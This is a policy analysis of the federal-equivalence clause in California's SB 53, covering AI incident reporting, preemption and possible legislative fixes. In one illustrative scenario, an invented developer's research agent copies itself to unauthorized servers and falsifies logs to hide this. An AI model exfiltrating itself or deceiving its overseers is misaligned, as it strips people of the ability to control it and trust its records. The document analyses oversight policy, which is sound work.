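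ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revisions but still objected to preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel matters for incident reporting because employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company failed to report. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive, since BillTrack50's summary of the FRONTIER Act's preemption does not mention them. But they cover warnings about breaches of SB 53 or serious catastrophic danger, so they might not protect an employee who reported a breach of only the federal act.

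The sponsors have a reasonable case for uniformity. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, contrasted the bill's uniform safety standards with a "fifty-state" approach. A developer subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois already has to track different deadlines and may have to file three reports about one incident. The FRONTIER Act would also improve on current California law in the range of incidents it covers. The main drawback for California would come later, if a new kind of incident appeared and the state had to wait for federal officials to add it.

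## Does the clause push standards up or hollow out the state duty?

The federal-equivalence clause probably gives federal agencies only a weak reason to raise their standards, because developers save little by no longer reporting to California. It could make the state duty meaningless if Cal OES designated a vague or neglected federal document, though Cal OES is not required to designate one. The state's loss would also depend on how it intends to use incident reports.

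Few people have published a view on this question. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the clause a "novel mechanism for federal deference" that should spare companies redundant reporting, and describes it as a template for harmonizing state and federal oversight. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee hoped it might lead to a national reporting standard. The closest to an opposing view is the blogger nomadsvagabonds' attack on OpenAI's 2025 proposal, but that proposal was much broader than the clause. Unless attributed, the arguments below are inferences from the statute and from other reporting rules, and nobody appears to have published them about this clause.

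### How the clause could raise standards

A federal agency that wants its standard to count in California has to match the state's reporting rules or come close. If its standard is weaker, developers will have two sets of duties and will probably complain. The duty to revoke keeps up this pressure, because developers would have to report to California again if the agency loosened its rules too far.

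California's minimum is low. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that most of SB 53's triggers require confirmed harm. The paper identifies incidents in which a developer can see the danger, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon, but cannot see any resulting harm because it happens outside the company's systems. A federal standard could miss the same incidents and still qualify.

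A federal agency also gains nothing under the clause by exceeding California's requirements. A standard that barely qualifies gives developers the same relief as one that requires them to report near-misses and hand over full logs. The clause therefore discourages federal standards weaker than California's but does not encourage stronger ones, unless the Legislature raises the state's requirements.

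One argument for the clause is that filing a single report would leave companies more time to deal with the incident and less reason to oppose a demanding federal standard. Duplicate reporting is a problem in cybersecurity. Jason Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites the federal government's count of 22 agencies that require cyber incident reports, only three of which accept another agency's form. Healey and Dab (2024), in *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations*, quote an estimate that some large firms may spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budgets on compliance reports.

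AI developers are nowhere near that point. Three states have frontier AI reporting laws, with almost identical definitions, and California's form asks for four items. Most of the work is deciding whether an event qualifies. A developer subject to New York's law would have to do that work anyway, so dropping the California report would save it little more than the time it takes to fill out the form.

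Federal agencies can also do things with a report that California can't. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and people died as a result, the FBI and the NSA could use classified information and work with allied governments. Even the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that law enforcement could act on some emergencies in ways that Cal OES might not be able to.

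But expertise varies among federal agencies too. Healey and Dab noted that CISA has far fewer people who understand banking than the financial regulators do, yet it will review banks' reports under CIRCIA. Staff at an office that mostly handles ransomware might likewise understand little of a report about a deceptive model.

Federal expertise is also a reason to send reports to the federal government, but developers can do that while still reporting to California. Cal OES may already forward reports to the federal government. An older Carnegie Endowment paper on cyber incidents argued that states can help federal agencies learn about incidents and filter out the less significant ones.

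The most distinctive argument for the clause is that it makes a developer that opts in to voluntary federal guidance answerable to California for following it. Companies can normally ignore such guidance without breaking any law, and federal officials are not satisfied with what companies volunteer. Starks (2026), in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*, reported that Brett Leatherman of the FBI thought companies misunderstood how the bureau uses their data.

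Only willing companies would take on this obligation, and they could drop it at any time. Large developers could also make the same promise in the safety framework that SB 53 requires them to publish, which must describe how they incorporate national standards and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company promised in its framework to report control incidents to NIST within ten days and then broke that promise, the state could seek a civil penalty, because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* expressly covers a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. That penalty is more certain than one for breaching a designated standard, and Cal OES would still receive the company's reports.

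Attaching penalties to guidance might even make the guidance worse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* argued that mandatory information sharing tends to make institutions share less, especially if they lack protection from liability. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but federal officials who want candid reports may have the same worry. If they knew that California might enforce every sentence of their guidance, they could write it more vaguely.

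### Is relief from one short report a large enough prize?

The clause would change federal policy only if developers valued the relief enough to lobby for a stronger federal standard and federal officials cared enough about that relief to write one.

The clause could save a developer very little money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has one critical safety incident every two years and spends $200,000 in legal and engineering time on each report to California. The clause would save it $100,000 a year, or 0.02% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Complying with a federal standard that had wider reporting triggers and required a root-cause analysis could easily cost more than that. On cost alone, the developer would then prefer a weak federal standard plus California's form to a strong federal standard alone.

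The events of 2026 also suggest that the clause has had little effect. In Hoefer's account, the White House task force's demand and the Key Practices came in quick succession after Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications. Hoefer does not mention California's clause as a motive. Officials seeking a designation would probably have covered stolen weights and deliberate misuse, which the Key Practices largely leave out.

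State laws do seem to influence Congress. Dunne described the draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June as an attempt to turn the regime of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. CSIS similarly found that states were testing approaches that could provide a blueprint for a federal law. Dunne also expected many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. These effects come from the state duties themselves and would exist even if SB 53 had no equivalence clause.

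The benefit of a federal standard would grow if more states accepted it in place of their own reporting rules. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced frontier AI bills. If ten states each had a separate form and deadline, and all ten accepted the same federal standard, a federal agency could spare developers ten state reports.

Federal officials pay attention to complaints about duplication. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rules to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But Congress can also end duplication by overriding state law, which would spare developers the state reports even if the federal standard did not match California's.

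### How the clause could hollow out the duty

The case that the clause hollows out the state duty starts with Cal OES's discretion. The Legislature gave the agency an undefined test and no list of factors. The companies that would benefit from a lenient decision have the most reason to petition for one. A future governor who wanted to help the industry might have Cal OES designate a weak document without asking the Legislature to change the law.

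The "substantially equivalent" floor limits this, because an opponent can challenge a designation in court. A challenge would work best against an obvious failure, such as a document with no reporting deadline, because a court would probably defer somewhat to Cal OES in a close case.

Cal OES's freedom to designate nothing is a stronger safeguard at present. Governor-elect Becerra has promised fuller incident reporting, and some state politicians have little faith in Washington. When Newsom signed a law on independent assessments, State Senator Jerry McNerney called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But this safeguard depends entirely on who is in office, because officials eager to make a designation could use the same discretion to make a bad one.

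Voluntary guidance is also often too vague to enforce. If designated guidance called for "prompt" notice, the Attorney General would have to prove that a report was not prompt, rather than just count the days as under California's ordinary rule.

Such guidance might well fail the equivalence test or the Office of Administrative Law's review for clarity. If it passed both, the duty to revoke would be little help. The guidance would be no vaguer than when Cal OES accepted it, so to revoke that acceptance, officials would have to admit that they had made a mistake.

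The most serious objection is that California may never see the reports. Neither the equivalence test nor the duty to revoke prevents this. The annual report to the Legislature would then undercount incidents, and legislators might conclude that the technology had become safer. The only safeguard is Cal OES's discretion to refuse to designate a document until the federal agency agrees to share the reports.

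A designation might also weaken California's response to emergencies. Newsom said that SB 53 would strengthen the state's ability to "monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents", in remarks quoted by GovTech. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise treats the 24-hour rule as a way for the state to respond rapidly. But that rule already lets a developer notify a suitable federal authority instead of a state one, so California can't currently count on the early warning that a designation would weaken.

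Enforcement could suffer more. In *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the AI news site Transformer argued that enforcement of an earlier version of the bill would depend on whistleblowers and whatever incident reports the Attorney General's office could piece together. It also noted that legislators had just removed the audits. An incident report can reveal that a company ignored its own safety framework, which is a separate violation. If the report goes only to a federal agency, the Attorney General may never learn of the incident or the violation.

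A supporter of the clause could reply that California would lose few reports. Singer and Phillips-Robins described the threshold for reporting as high, and warned that receiving less information might hamper governments' ability to address future harms. The supporter could also cite the Legislature's finding that mandatory reporting is needed to inform "the government and the public", since the finding does not specify which government. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset on legal compliance, reproduces the finding. The supporter's reply would be much weaker if California widened its definition of a critical safety incident, because a designation could then divert many more reports.

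Finally, a federal standard can weaken in practice while its text stays the same. Suppose a budget cut reduces the number of people reviewing AI incident reports at an agency from 20 to two. Cal OES would probably have no duty to revoke the designation, because subdivision (h), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, concerns only the document's standards and intended purpose.

Federal priorities can change quickly enough to make this a realistic concern. CSIS cites the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as one sign that safety had faded from the language of American AI policy, although concern revived in 2026 after new models showed stronger hacking abilities. The renaming doesn't prove that any federal agency has stopped reading reports. But if one did, Cal OES would have trouble finding out, because the reports that might reveal the neglect would go to that agency. If Cal OES did find out,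 it could probably repeal the designation.

### What are the reports for?

Healey's work helps explain why these arguments are hard to compare. Healey argued that attempts to harmonize cyber reporting will never succeed until governments understand why they need the information. The decisions a report is meant to support determine how quickly it must arrive and what it must contain.

Healey and Dab criticized CIRCIA for imposing the same 72-hour deadline on urgent information and information that can wait. When a ransomware group disrupted the Colonial Pipeline, for example, the Department of Homeland Security needed to know immediately so that it could assess the danger to the public. Information for judging security controls or calculating insurance risks can usually arrive over weeks or months.

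The European Union's AI Act varies its deadlines more. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that incident reporting should help people identify and reduce potential harms before they become catastrophes, encourage cooperation between government and companies, and narrow the gap in what each knows. The state could use reports to respond to emergencies, enforce the law, or learn how AI systems fail. This three-part division applies Healey's approach to SB 53, but neither Healey nor the Legislature set it out.

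In an emergency, someone who can act has to hear about the incident within hours. That might be a federal agency if an AI system is attacking power companies in several states. But if a model has helped someone release a pathogen in Fresno, county health officers and local hospitals need to know at once. A designation would be safe for emergency response only if the federal standard had an emergency deadline like California's and the federal agency reliably warned the state. Losing the ordinary 15-day report would matter much less, because many emergencies would be over or public by then.

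A designation could do real harm to enforcement. The Attorney General would lose leads about violations, and an agency such as NIST, which issues voluntary guidance, could not penalize companies for ignoring that guidance. A federal statute with strong penalties could make up for much of this. Even without a designation, though, a company that expects the state to use a report against it may write as little as the four-item form allows.

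A federal system could be better than California's for learning from incidents. Hoefer explained that a collection of reports would give evaluators actual behavior to test for, give standards bodies evidence about which precautions work, and help insurers see which controls reduce risk. This requires many detailed reports, and a delay of a few weeks does little harm. People would probably learn more from one national collection than from separate ones in California, New York and Illinois.

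A national collection could also connect events that no single company sees in full. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* lists this as one of three conditions that together justify raising an alarm before harm occurs, along with a short time to intervene and a high probability of severe, irreversible harm. A federal standard that covered near-misses might therefore be more useful for learning than California's, even if it gave developers 30 days to report.

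California would still need access to the results. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, treating the system as an "iterative learning process" and possibly letting agencies expand it. Without reports, the state would find it harder to know what to add. It would also find it harder to follow the broader strategy that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* attributes to it, of beginning with transparency and building the evidence for future regulation.

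California's report does not serve any of these purposes very well. Fifteen days is too long to wait in an emergency, and a short statement has too little detail for serious learning. The report is probably most useful as a lead for investigators. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argued that SB 53 should be judged by the value of the information it produces, and warned that routine filings could push legislators toward heavier regulation. By that test, replacing the current report with a detailed federal one could leave the public better off, as long as the federal agency shares what it learns.

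### Four scenarios

The table compares the state's position with and without a designation. The row for a strong federal statute assumes that Congress does not preempt SB 53.

| Scenario | Who receives the report | What can be enforced | What California learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No designation | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency | The state duty, with penalties for large developers only | Basic facts about each critical safety incident, but little about less serious failures |
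| Strong federal statute designated | The federal agency, for developers that opt in under California's clause | The federal statute under federal law, and at least a complete failure to report under state law | Only what the agency or developer shares, unless the statute requires more |
| Voluntary guidance designated | The federal agency for developers that opt in, Cal OES for the rest | No federal penalty, and a state case that could be hard to prove if the guidance is vague | Which developers opted in, and full state reports only from the others |
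| Designated standard later weakened | The federal agency, if it still accepts reports, until Cal OES revokes the designation | Probably the original dated text under state law, even if the agency has loosened its rules | Possibly nothing, including that the agency has stopped reviewing reports |

To see how much these differences could matter, suppose that on 3 March 2028 Calder, the invented developer from the earlier examples, discovers that one of its research agents has copied itself to unauthorized servers and falsified logs to hide this from the company. Nobody is hurt, but the incident clearly demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it is a critical safety incident.

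Without a designation, Calder must report to Cal OES by 18 March. It can describe the incident in a few sentences and withhold the logs. Cal OES then has little evidence to investigate, but it knows the incident happened and can count it in the next annual report.

Now suppose Congress has passed a statute requiring a report within 72 hours, followed by the logs and a root-cause analysis, and Calder has opted in. Federal officials hear about the incident by 6 March and learn far more than Cal OES would have. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argued that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime, and attributed recent failures to faulty test environments that existing cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Detailed federal reports could help test that diagnosis. But California's annual count stays at zero unless someone shares Calder's report with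 the state.

Under designated guidance that calls for "prompt" notice, Calder might not report until 14 April and then explain that it needed six weeks to reconstruct what the agent did. The federal agency cannot impose a penalty. The Attorney General might hear about the delay only from an employee, and would then have to persuade a court that six weeks was too long.

In the last scenario, Calder files its federal report on time, but because of budget cuts, nobody reads it until the summer. Calder has complied with state law, and Cal OES has no reason to suspect a problem. Of the three designations, only the strong statute clearly improves on the current system, and even under that statute California could know less than it does now.

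### Changes that would reduce the risk

The most valuable change would be to require developers that use the federal route to send Cal OES a copy of each report at the same time, as New York does. This would take developers almost no work. The main drawback is the security risk of another government office holding details of a company's weaknesses. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations raised a similar concern about internal-use summaries in 2025, warning that Cal OES would have to protect them from criminals and foreign adversaries.

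The Legislature would need to exempt classified information, perhaps with an unclassified summary in its place. Companies might also write less candidly unless the Legislature limited the Attorney General's use of the copy in court, but that limit would leave the state with less evidence.

Federal agencies could share the reports instead, as CIRCIA requires them to do with CISA. Healey and Dab suggested a clearinghouse that would receive all incident reports and forward the details to whichever agency needed them. A version that included the states would let developers file once and still keep California informed. But it would require federal money and cooperation, and a single store of reports about AI failures would be an attractive target for hackers.

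The Legislature could also replace "to the extent that" with a plain statement that the state duty continues for any incident the federal document does not cover. Developers could then no longer use gaps in a federal standard to avoid reporting, but they would have to check every incident against two sets of definitions, which would remove much of the convenience the clause was meant to provide.

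A mandatory annual review of each designation would address slow decline. For the review to be effective, the Legislature would have to make designation conditional on the federal agency actually operating its reporting system. Cal OES would need staff qualified to judge this, and the federal agency might refuse to provide figures on how it handles reports. If a late review automatically ended a designation, developers might have to change reporting channels.

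The penalty provision needs a smaller correction. The Legislature could add failure to meet a designated reporting standard to the violations that can bring a large developer a civil penalty. This would settle most of the doubt about enforcement, but fewer companies would opt in, especially to guidance that includes dozens of practices besides reporting.

The most drastic change would be to bar non-binding documents altogether. This would remove the risk that a company could satisfy a clear state duty by following vague advice, but Cal OES would have nothing to consider until a binding federal reporting rule took effect, and the state would lose the chance to make voluntary guidance enforceable. A narrower rule could admit guidance only if it defined the events to report and set a deadline in hours or days. That would preserve the chance to make guidance enforceable, but federal officials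 who wanted their advice to stay flexible would have little reason to meet the conditions.
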